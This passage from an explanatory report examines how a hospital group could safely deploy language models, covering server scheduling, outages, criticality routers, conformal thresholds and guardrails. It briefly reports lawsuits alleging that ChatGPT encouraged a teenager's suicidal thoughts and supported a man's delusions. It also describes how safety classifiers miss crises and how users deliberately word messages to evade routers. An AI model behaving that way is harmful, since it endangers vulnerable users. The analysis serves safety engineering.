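The expression in brackets adds up the memory that a request occupies at each step until it is finished.

Suppose a request for urgency advice has 3,000 tokens of input, mostly protocols, and 300 of output. The tokens it holds in memory, added up over every step of generating the answer, total 945,150. That is about 17 times the total for a visitor's question with 500 tokens of input and 100 of output. A server that has room for 600,000 tokens and performs 40 steps a second can handle at most about 25 requests for urgency advice a second. If the provider releases a version that writes answers twice as long, the limit falls to about 12. An update meant to make answers more thorough could therefore make patients wait, even if every answer is better.

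The surest protection is to reserve servers for the critical uses. Providers often do something similar for their own convenience. According to *Efficient LLM Serving on Hybrid Real-time and Best-effort Requests* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), they commonly run interactive and background work on separate groups of machines. There must be enough interactive machines for the busiest hour, so many are idle at night. Wan and colleagues' system runs both kinds of work on the same machines and gives priority to interactive requests. It cut the delay for interactive requests by up to 74% compared with standard serving software, with little loss of background work.

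Other schedulers rank customers by importance. *PROSERVE* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It gives each token that arrives on time a value, which is higher for more important customers, and tries to maximise the total. In tests on two Qwen models, this total was up to 35% higher than with other schedulers, and the share of requests that met their time targets rose by up to 52%.

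A scheduler that maximises total value can serve a less important request first. When the server is overloaded, Huang and colleagues' scheduler first picks the urgent requests with the most value per unit of processing time. Suppose a dose check has a value of 2 and needs 40 milliseconds, while a visitor's question has a value of 1 and needs 10. The dose check scores 0.05 per millisecond and the question 0.1, so the question goes first. Raising the value of a dose check to 10 would reverse the order. In the experiments, raising the value of important requests increased the share that arrived on time but did not guarantee that any particular one would.

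Huang and colleagues also tried giving each class of customer its own servers. They recommend sharing because the total value was much lower with separate servers. But the important requests did well on their own servers, and the loss fell on the other requests. A retailer may reasonably reject that trade-off, but a hospital group might accept slower answers about the café in exchange for a dose check that does not depend on how many people ask about the café.

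Vestrum, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Beyond Binary Priorities*, simulated schedulers with up to ten levels of priority. With three levels, the median wait for the first token was about 0.3 seconds at the top level and over 3 seconds at the bottom. Four levels gave the best balance of speed and cost. The response time that only 1% of requests exceeded was then up to 3.1 times shorter than under an older scheduler. That advantage fell to about 2.1 times when the researchers raised the number of requests from 10,000 to 15,000, because nearly every server was full and the scheduler had nowhere to move work. Priority therefore helped less when the servers were busiest, when the hospital would need it most.

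These targets differ in kind from the deadlines of embedded systems. If 99% of dose checks finish within 5 seconds and nurses run 2,000 a day, 20 checks a day take longer, and the target does not limit how much longer. Vestal's method adds up the longest time that each competing task may take. Engineers can do that for an infusion pump because they know all its tasks and how often each can start. A shared model server gets unpredictable numbers of requests from strangers, and its operators cannot know in advance how long an answer will be. Dong and Cao prove a limit on the expected number of memory overflows, so some may still happen. Huang and colleagues' estimates of processing time are wrong by about 4.5% on average, which is good for planning but does not limit the largest error.

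A hospital with its own server could come closer to guaranteeing a maximum response time by limiting the length of each request and answer, and the number of requests it processes at once. On any server, the product can at least enforce a deadline. If no answer arrives within ten seconds, it can show "NOT CHECKED" and tell the nurse to use the ordinary procedure.

Paying a provider for priority may not be enough to isolate critical uses. OpenAI (2026) reports that a fault on 2 June 2026 slowed requests to one of its services for more than two hours, affecting Priority Processing customers as well as pay-as-you-go customers. Spare capacity also has to be reachable. On 14 July, a configuration change crowded ChatGPT's web traffic onto a small part of the available capacity, and some users could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

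### When the service is down

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time. Claude's outage, which Anthropic attributed to its infrastructure, ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

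An outage can injure someone even if the model says nothing wrong. A patient who describes chest pain and sees only a loading symbol may keep waiting for the app. The more a group relies on the service, the more harm an outage does. A hospital could cut its triage staff by the same proportion as the voice agent in North Carolina reduced their calls. If the agent then failed, the remaining nurses would get nearly three times as many calls.

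A second provider is usually a useful backup. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that all three services rarely fail at once. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages of 3 September. However, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to "compute partners" affected by an outage at its Memphis data centre. Two AI companies can depend on the same data centre without their customers knowing, so a hospital choosing a backup needs to ask where each model runs.

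A provider's services can also depend on outside suppliers. On 23 July, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the interface through which other companies use its models. According to OpenAI (2026), service had partly recovered when the supplier's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption, and full recovery took nearly seven hours. Two days later, an incompatible configuration update broke an internal service that handled logins for the same three products (OpenAI, 2026). A hospital that had bought access to two of these products as a precaution would have found both affected.

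Running the model on the hospital's own servers removes these dependencies but adds others. A single server in a basement may well fail more often than a large provider's service, so the group needs a second one with its own power supply, and staff who can repair either one at night.

### Fixed versions and second copies

Some providers let customers request a particular dated version of a model. This fixes the weights but not necessarily the software or chips that run them, which can also affect the answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers track such changes. The hospital group could record the fingerprint with each answer and rerun its critical tests whenever the fingerprint changes.

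To control everything, the group would need dedicated servers and a model whose weights it can keep. The university hospital that put Qwen3-235B on its own servers has both. It can keep the weights, serving software, number format, chips and maximum batch size constant, test the combination, and change it only when ready. But it has to install security updates itself, each of which could require new tests, and it goes without the provider's improvements. A model frozen in 2025 has learnt nothing about a drug approved in 2026, although the product can supply current documents with each request.

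Suppose the group runs one copy of the model for letters and another for dose checks, each on its own servers. An aircraft engineer would consider the copies independent in space and time. But both have the same weights, so if the model has learnt the wrong maximum dose for a drug, both copies contain that error. Separating the copies protects each from later changes to the other, but not from mistakes the model had already learnt.

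The difference matters if the group counts the second copy as a second opinion. Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous dose in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million. But if a model is wrong about one drug in 1,000, two copies will both be wrong about that drug, so the rate at which both miss stays near one in 1,000. Rounding or random choice may occasionally make the copies disagree, which is a useful sign of a doubtful case, but their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The second copy does provide a spare if the first server fails.

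The group could also fine-tune the dose-check copy on dose questions. Later training for letters would no longer affect this copy, but the fine-tuning can have side effects, and its benefit is uncertain. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model answered medical questions better in 12.1% of the comparisons and worse in 38.2%. The other differences were not statistically significant. All these models are now old, but few comparisons isolate the effect of medical training so cleanly.

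### Dobbe's case for simpler models

A different model can avoid mistakes that a copy would repeat. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that many safety-critical settings should not use general models and would do better with less complex models or other solutions.

The argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents result from interactions between technology, people and organisations. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, takes up what the American engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that steel places on a bridge builder, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe sees general models as the extreme case, because even their developers cannot explain how they work inside and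 are far removed from the nurses and pharmacists who know what a particular ward needs. Filters added afterwards may make the outputs more reliable, but they cannot rule out unsafe ones.

By Dobbe's own account, however, a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, for example, but airlines can use them because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. By the same reasoning, a general model could be acceptable wherever the rest of the system catches its errors.

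The objection to general models is therefore strongest for urgency advice, where there may be nobody to catch a mistake. But a simple model is also hardest to build for this use, because patients describe their symptoms in their own words, leave out important facts and play down how ill they feel. A dose check suits a simple program much better because it works with a drug, a number and a weight. Dobbe does not compare how well simple and general models perform on such tasks, so the argument gives the group a reason to look for a simpler design first but does not prove that one will work better.

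### Specialised tools against general ones

Published comparisons do not consistently favour general models over specialised ones. The NYU Langone study found that general models beat two specialised medical products, though the maker of one disputes the result. In law, the results have been mixed.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three specialised legal research tools and GPT-4 on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. GPT-4 had to answer from memory, while the legal tools could search legal databases.

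The later *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT, this time with web access, with three legal research tools and with lawyers. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools, but scored 70% for the quality of its sources, compared with their average of 76%. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so comparing their results does not measure progress. Together, they suggest that much of a specialised tool's advantage comes from its sources. A hospital could gain some of that advantage by giving a general model its own protocols and drug references.

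None of these comparisons tests Dobbe's proposal, because the specialised products are also based on large language models and are about as hard to inspect as ChatGPT. A real test would compare a general model with a simple program on a task both can perform.

Average scores are also a poor guide to the rare errors that matter most. Tools that are right 78% and 74% of the time both fall far short of what a function at level D needs. For a hospital group, the better reasons to buy a specialised medical product may come from the vendor rather than the model. The vendor can state a medical purpose, accept the resulting legal duties, announce changes in advance and provide evidence for that one use. But if the vendor builds on the same general model that the group already uses, the product may repeat that model's mistakes. The group should ask which model the product uses before counting it as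 independent.

### Doing without the general model

A program for checking doses can be very simple. Pharmacists draw up a table of the maximum dose of each drug per kilogram of body weight, with adjustments for age and kidney function. If the limit for a single dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 12 kg may have up to 180 mg. The program blocks an order for 1,800 mg. If the chart does not give the child's weight, the program reports that it cannot check the dose.

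Unlike with a general model, a pharmacist can read the program's whole table, engineers can test every row just above and just below its limit, and the program answers in a fraction of a second, with an upper bound that engineers can calculate.

The program still depends on the patient's record, so if someone has entered a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, both the program and a general model will use the wrong figure. A fixed table also cannot account for a note explaining that a patient in palliative care has built up a tolerance to morphine. The program will flag a dose that is right for that patient, and nurses who see too many needless warnings begin to ignore them. The group would have to compare this harm with the harm from doses that a general model wrongly approves.

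For urgency advice, the equivalent is a questionnaire with fixed answers, like the protocols many telephone services use. It might begin with questions about chest pain, breathlessness and sudden weakness, and direct anyone who answers yes to call an ambulance. Clinicians can check every path through it. But the woman whose chest has felt tight since dinner might not call it pain. She might select "indigestion" and see no more questions about her heart. A general model could pick up the tightness from her own description, but it could also reinforce her belief that it is probably nothing. Finding out which system misses more emergencies requires testing both on the same patients.

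The group could therefore choose a different step for each use. The dose check could rely on a table, the urgency advice could run on a fixed version with reserved servers, and the letters and visitors' questions could stay on the provider's shared service. But this would not help a patient who types her symptoms into the visitors' chatbot, because it would still run on the shared service.

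## Routing requests by criticality

A router is the component that decides which model, settings or person handles a request. If a patient types her symptoms into the visitors' chatbot, her message will be handled as urgent only if a router redirects it.

### Declared and inferred routing

In declared routing, the product, the account or a form sets the criticality level before any software reads the message. For example, anything a nurse enters in the dose-check form goes to the dose check. In inferred routing, a classifier reads the message and estimates how critical it is.

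ChatGPT routes requests using both what users declare and what it infers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the Health space of January 2026, which users open to declare a health question. If they ask the question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT has to infer the topic before it can suggest moving to Health, which it may do. In the same month, OpenAI began to infer users' ages from signs such as how old the account is and when its owner is active. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get extra safeguards, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. This corrects errors in only one direction, because a teenager misclassified as an adult has little reason to report the error.

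Declared routing is predictable. The rule fits in a line of code, engineers can test every entrance, and users can know which service they are using. But it relies on people choosing the right entrance, and someone who thinks her tight chest is indigestion won't open an app for urgent symptoms. Inferred routing can help her because it doesn't require her to know that her question is urgent, but the group has to accept the classifier's mistakes.

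### An inferred router, step by step

Suppose the woman with the tight chest asks the visitors' chatbot whether the car park is open late, and mentions her chest in passing. An inferred router would handle her message in five steps:

1. **Features.** The router turns the message into something it can score. This may be a list of words it contains, or an embedding, a long row of numbers that represents its meaning. The router may add earlier messages or the patient's age.
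2. **Score.** A classifier computes a number between 0 and 1, say 0.04. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 4 in 100 messages with this score are critical.
3. **Threshold.** The router compares the score with a limit that the group has set in advance, say 0.01.
4. **Destination.** Her score is above the limit, so the message goes to the urgency advice, to a nurse or to a screen with the emergency number. A message below the limit stays with the visitors' chatbot.
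5. **Fallback.** The classifier may crash, take too long or fail to recognise the language. The router needs a rule for these cases too, and the safe rule is to send the message to the strict destination.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a router for patients who have recently left hospital. It sorts messages into four classes. Messages about life-threatening symptoms, such as chest pain or severe bleeding, go straight to a human clinician, and no language model answers them. Routine medical questions go to a chatbot, and requests about appointments or bills go to non-clinical services. The router ends the session if a message is empty, irrelevant or malicious. It also records whether the patient is a child, is pregnant or has a critical allergy, and passes this to every later component.

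Fixed clinical indicators trigger the emergency route, however the general model classifies the message. This protects against a common-cause failure in which the same model underestimates a symptom both as router and as adviser. However, a fixed list covers only the indicators its writers thought of. The fourth class, unreadable messages, is also risky because someone having a stroke may type something that looks like nonsense. Ending that session would be the worst error the router could make, so unreadable messages should go to a person as well.

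### The arithmetic of rare emergencies

Because most messages are harmless, even a good router's output looks poor. Suppose a public service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are critical. The table compares two settings of its router.

| | Cautious about false alarms | Cautious about misses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical messages caught | 95%: 4,750 | 99%: 4,950 |
| Critical messages missed | 250 | 50 |
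| Harmless messages diverted | 2%: 19,900 | 10%: 99,500 |
| All messages diverted | 24,650 | 104,450 |
| Share of diverted messages that are critical | 19% | Under 5% |

A visitors' chatbot that receives 2,000 messages a day, with the same share of emergencies, would divert about 49 messages a day at the first setting and miss one emergency every two days. At the second setting, it would divert about 209 messages a day and miss one emergency every ten days.

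Real emergencies can be even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. If only 0.05% of messages were critical, the first router in the table would divert more than 20,000 messages a day, and only about 2% of those would be real cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because these cases are so rare. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

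### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Moving from the first setting to the second catches 200 more emergencies and diverts 79,600 more harmless messages, or 398 false alarms for each extra emergency caught. The second setting is therefore better if one missed emergency is worse than 398 false alarms. Diverting every message would also catch the last 50 emergencies, with 17,910 more false alarms for each one.

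The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single message. Let p be the probability that it is critical, M the cost of missing an emergency and F the cost of a false alarm. Diverting the message is better if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the router should send a message to the strict destination when the probability that it is critical exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In this example 0.5% of all messages are critical, so a message the router has no information about should go there by default. The router's main task is then to pick out the messages that are clearly safe. The strict destination becomes the default once a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

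The burden of a false alarm depends on where diverted messages go. If they go to a slower and more careful model, a false alarm adds a few seconds and uses a little more computing. If they go to nurses who spend two minutes on each, the first setting in the table needs about 100 nurses working eight-hour shifts and the second about 435. Real emergencies also have to wait behind false alarms, and the wait grows with the number of alarms.

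### OpenAI's safety router

OpenAI tried the best-known inferred router for safety in ChatGPT in September 2025, after several deaths. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In another case, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had appeared to support his delusions.

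OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast and reasoning models. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

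Users noticed the switching before OpenAI explained it. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that on 27 September a user's investigation revealed that ChatGPT was silently passing prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder, Lex's tests found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona. Some users felt patronised and wanted to know when and why the switch happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that many of the angry users were paying for a model of their choice. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one of them complained that the tone often changed after a switch. A notice said that GPT-5 had answered, but the menu still showed GPT-4o.

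Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The router selected a model for each message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

The complaints are to be expected. When real crises are rare, most of the people a router diverts are not in crisis, and they are the ones who notice that their chatbot has changed. But nobody can tell from complaints how many people in danger the router helped, or how many it missed.

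Within a week, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October explain that the company had trained this model to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did, so users got an equally good answer sooner. In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest plans to reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that this also ended the forwarding of distressed users. They may have lost little, because their new default was GPT-5.2 Instant, the successor to the model that had been receiving the sensitive messages.

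The system has changed a lot since then. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In March it made automatic switching to reasoning a setting that paying users can turn on or off, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a slider and a "Think" button that let users choose the reasoning effort themselves. The company also now relies more on its default models for safety. It is unclear from outside whether ChatGPT still sends individual messages to a different model when a user is in distress. A hospital that relied on a provider's router would need notice of every such change, because tests of the old model would reveal little about the new one.

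### What measured routers miss

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company that makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, examined 20,000 real conversations with it. Ash is a system of this kind, with a safety classifier that works separately from the model that talks to the user. A language model acting as judge picked out conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read the ones the classifier had not flagged. They confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier had flagged another 456 of the conversations the judge picked out. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed about 15% of the real cases the judge picked out.

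Ash's conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases, so a second layer caught most of the cases the first one missed. The clinicians also read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered resources in all six. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that failed in a third of such cases would still get all six right about one time in eleven.

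*MHDash* (2026) tested eight models on sorting mental-health conversations by risk. The best result it highlights for suicidal thoughts came from GPT-4o mini, which missed 26% of cases. Every model missed more than half of the cases of risky behaviour. Most of the misses were moderate-risk cases, which were much harder to recognise than severe ones.

For physical symptoms, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools rated between 2% and 17% of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8% and 29% as more urgent. The studies defined these errors differently, and none attributed serious harm to the tool. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer general models on high-risk questions about breathing problems, collecting 50 answers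 from each. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The models were advising patients rather than routing messages, but a router has to make much the same judgement from the same words.

In Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health, the product understated more than half of the emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the emergencies it understated involved only two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and that asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product recognised emergencies with obvious signs but missed those in which the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

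### How routers fail

Danger can build up over many messages, none of which looks alarming alone. A patient might mention a new tablet on Monday, a headache on Wednesday and blurred vision on Friday. A router that scores each message separately may never reach its threshold. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) studied long mental-health conversations and concluded that a model's safety in a single exchange does not predict its safety over many. About half of the violations it recorded were reassurances given with unjustified certainty.

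OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger into later conversations. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In the company's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries don't yet cover physical illness. They also conflict with the separation of conversations that protects one use from another. If the hospital group blocks the visitors' chatbot from accessing anything a patient wrote elsewhere, its router can't detect a pattern across those conversations either.

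People also play down their symptoms, or others do it for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of answers when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Slightly more than half of all changes were towards less urgent care. In clear-cut cases, the effect was not significant.

Ambiguous wording is harder to test because researchers tend to write clear messages. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours to describe self-harm and how imminent it was, and the classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that models left out safety information more often when messages were long and resembled what people in distress write. The hospital group should therefore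 test its router on real messages to its own services, including any irrelevant details they contain, such as remarks about parking.

A router can also respond to the wrong features of a request. ChatGPT Health shows a banner with a crisis line when it detects suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the banner in all 16 answers when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood tests. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. ChatGPT can also alert parents, but these alerts may fail even in plain cases. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked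 teenage accounts without triggering an alert.

Even a correct switch can lose context. Suppose the router sends the woman's remark about her chest to the urgency advice, which asks whether the tightness spreads to her arm. She answers "a bit, yes". If the router scores this reply alone, the reply looks harmless and goes back to the visitors' chatbot, which has no record of the question. The group can avoid this by passing the whole conversation along and keeping it at the higher level until a clinician or a fixed rule closes the case.

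Some people will also word their messages deliberately to get past a router or to obtain the treatment they prefer.

### Choosing when to defer, with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a router's threshold in a way that limits its error rate on new cases. Suppose clinicians have collected 999 real emergencies from the hospital's chats, and the group wants to miss at most 1% of emergencies. It scores all 999, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next emergency is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places among theirs. Ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

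The method guarantees a limit on misses even with a poor classifier, but it does not limit false alarms. With a poor classifier, the threshold is very low, so the router diverts many harmless messages.

The 1% is an average over all the samples the clinicians might have collected. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, that the risk on new data stays below a level α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, the group accepts one chance in twenty that its sample was misleading and the true rate is above 1%. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, models' verbal confidence ratings tend to take only a few values, so a small change in the threshold has either no effect or a large one.

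Researchers have applied the idea to several kinds of deferral. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates a switch between a primary model and a more cautious "guardian" without retraining either. It cites an earlier framework, KnowNo, that calls in a human when uncertainty is too high. *RACER* (2026) adds the calibration to an existing router, which then returns a set of suitable models instead of just one.

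All these guarantees need exchangeability, which means that if the old and new cases were shuffled together, nobody could tell which came first. *Taming Variability* (2025) leaves for future work three situations in which this fails: the kind of cases changes, the prompts change, or cases depend on earlier ones. A hospital faces all three, because winter brings different emergencies from summer, a redesigned app changes what people type, and each message in a conversation depends on the last.

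The collection of emergencies may also be unrepresentative from the start. If clinicians find them mainly among the messages that the old router diverted, the collection will lack the emergencies that router missed, and the new threshold will be too high. A limit on the average miss rate also doesn't guarantee a low rate for any particular group of patients. If a tenth of patients play down their symptoms, a router could miss 9.1% of their emergencies and 0.1% of everyone else's, and still miss only 1% overall.

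For very strict limits, conformal calibration needs more data than is available. To promise fewer than one miss in 100,000 this way, the group would need 99,999 labelled emergencies. The method is still a better way to choose a threshold than intuition, and it requires the group to collect real cases.

### The router needs the strictest level

Suppose the urgency advice gives a dangerous answer in one emergency in 100,000. The router misses one emergency in 100, and the visitors' chatbot answers half of those dangerously. About one in 200 of the emergencies that people type into the visitors' chatbot then ends in a dangerous answer, and improving the urgency advice would barely change that rate. Because the router decides which requests get the strict treatment, it must meet the strictest level required of any system it routes to, just as a monitor must. In the hospital group that is level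 D, and none of the classifiers measured above comes near it.

If the group relied on the visitors' chatbot to catch what the router misses, as Ash's conversational model usually did, its safety argument would depend on that chatbot. The chatbot would then need the evidence that routing was supposed to make unnecessary. Adding a fixed list of danger signs helps, but the list and the classifier may miss the same emergencies, such as when someone says her chest is "a bit tight since dinner."

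Declared routing is easier to defend, because a rule that ties each form to a destination can meet level D with ordinary engineering. The remaining risk is that someone uses the wrong service. The group could replace free text in the visitors' chatbot with buttons for parking, visiting hours and the café, and add a permanent button for anybody who feels ill. Visitors would lose some convenience, but they could no longer type symptoms into a service that isn't prepared for them.

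The group could instead keep the free text and treat every message as critical by default. It may be able to afford this at 2,000 messages a day, although answers about parking would become slower and more guarded. This would cost a service with millions of messages much more, so large providers have a stronger reason to infer which messages are critical.

An inferred router is still useful on top of either arrangement if it can only raise a request's level. If it fails, the message stays at the level its entrance declared. The classifier may catch some emergencies, but the group has to justify the declared level as if the classifier were switched off. For a visitors' chatbot with buttons, that level can be ordinary quality management. With free text it is D, because somebody will eventually type in a symptom.

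## Setting stronger guardrails for more critical uses

After a request reaches the right service, the hospital group still has to protect people from bad answers. It can do this with guardrails, which are controls around a model that block, change or escalate its inputs or outputs. The group can give each use its own guardrails without changing the shared weights, so it can put much more effort into guarding urgency advice than letters.

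### Five kinds of guardrail

The easiest guardrail to add is an instruction in the system prompt, such as telling the model to question any dose that looks wrong. A classifier takes more work, but it can score each message before the general model processes it and each answer before anyone reads it. The product can also tie answers to approved sources by supplying the hospital's own protocols with each request and rejecting answers that don't cite them. A second model can check the first one's answer. The group can also restrict access so that only logged-in nurses can open the dose check.

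Providers also restrict access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model aimed at life-science research. Restricting access limits who can use or misuse the model's answers, but it doesn't improve them.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that no single kind of guardrail covers everything for robots. A filter that limits a robot's movements can prevent a collision, but cannot tell when handing somebody a knife is dangerous. A language model that judges the robot's plans may notice that danger, but it can hallucinate and is too slow to stop a moving arm. They therefore propose several specialised guardrails outside the main model. Engineers should be able to verify and update each one separately, and the robot must not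 be able to bypass them. Safety training inside the model improves its usual behaviour but leaves nothing to stop an unsafe action when the training fails.

The hospital's dose table and a language model complement each other in the same way. The table reliably stops an overdose of any drug it lists, and the model can interpret notes that the table cannot.

### Nobody can measure where the rails stand

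McDermid, Jia and Habli, who wrote about upstream and downstream safety, object to the word "guardrail". They and their colleague Clegg wrote a white paper on the subject, which the University of York introduced in *New white paper* (2024). They argue that the metaphor misleads because nobody can measure where an AI model's guardrails are. Engineers can survey and crash-test a motorway barrier, but they cannot survey the line between the questions a chatbot answers and those it refuses, because a small change of wording can move a question across it.

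Practitioners still argue about the word "guardrails". *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (dxw, 2026) describes a debate within a consultancy. Critics there pointed out that a broken barrier on a cliff road usually shows where it gave way, and they worried that the word gives clients a false sense of security. Tests can give a useful estimate of how often a classifier fails on a given set of messages, but they don't reveal which untested messages will get past it.

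McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli recommend thinking in terms of a hierarchy of risk controls with five steps. Workplace safety has long used such a hierarchy, in which people consider the most effective controls first. The hospital group could apply the workplace version like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard. The group decides that its app will not discuss doses for babies at all.
2. Substitute something less dangerous. A table of maximum doses replaces the general model in the dose check.
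3. Add engineering controls. A program withholds any answer that names a dose above the table's limit.
4. Add administrative controls, which are rules and training for people. Nurses must compare each result with the chart.
5. Give people protective equipment. A factory hands out gloves, and the nearest equivalent for a patient at home is a warning to call an ambulance if she gets worse.

Most guardrails belong in the lower half of this list. A classifier is an engineering control, but a weaker one than the metal cage around a saw, because whether it fails depends on how the text is worded. An instruction in the system prompt is like a rule on a staff noticeboard, because nothing enforces it. A disclaimer belongs at the bottom, and the group cannot assume that the model will supply one. *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* (Morton) reports a study by Roxana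 Daneshjou of Stanford and colleagues, which found that medical disclaimers in public models' answers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025 and had become rare.

Under the hierarchy, the choice of guardrails also comes after the decision whether to use a general model, so the group should ask whether the dose check needs one before comparing classifiers for it.

### What a safety reminder achieves

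Instructions are weak but take almost no effort to add. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, a team led by Mount Sinai measured how much they help. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave 20 models with public weights clinical cases that contained an unsafe instruction, and each model chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Of the 601 cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a database of hospital records. In some runs the researchers added a short reminder to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety.

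The models chose a potentially harmful action in 16.6% of runs without the reminder and in 10.1% with it, and 19 of the 20 models improved. About three in five of the potentially harmful choices therefore remained.

The models' answers also sometimes varied when the researchers repeated a case ten times under the same conditions. All ten answers fell in the same category in 80.4% of these sets, but some of the remaining sets included both safe and potentially harmful choices. A hospital that tested its reminder only once on each case could easily conclude that it had fixed a problem that would return on the next run.

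The figures measure obedience in prepared multiple-choice cases, and the researchers say these results do not estimate the risk in a working hospital. Obedience is only one source of error. A reminder may help when the model would otherwise go along with a doctor's order for ten times the right dose. But if the model has learnt the wrong maximum dose, the order does not conflict with what it learnt, and the reminder adds no new information.

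An earlier Mount Sinai study supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave six models 300 cases, and without safeguards the models elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values or symptoms in up to 83% of them. Cautionary prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, according to Medical Economics (2025).

A reminder is therefore worth adding to every medical use, and no reason to leave out anything else.

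### Cheap screening first, close inspection second

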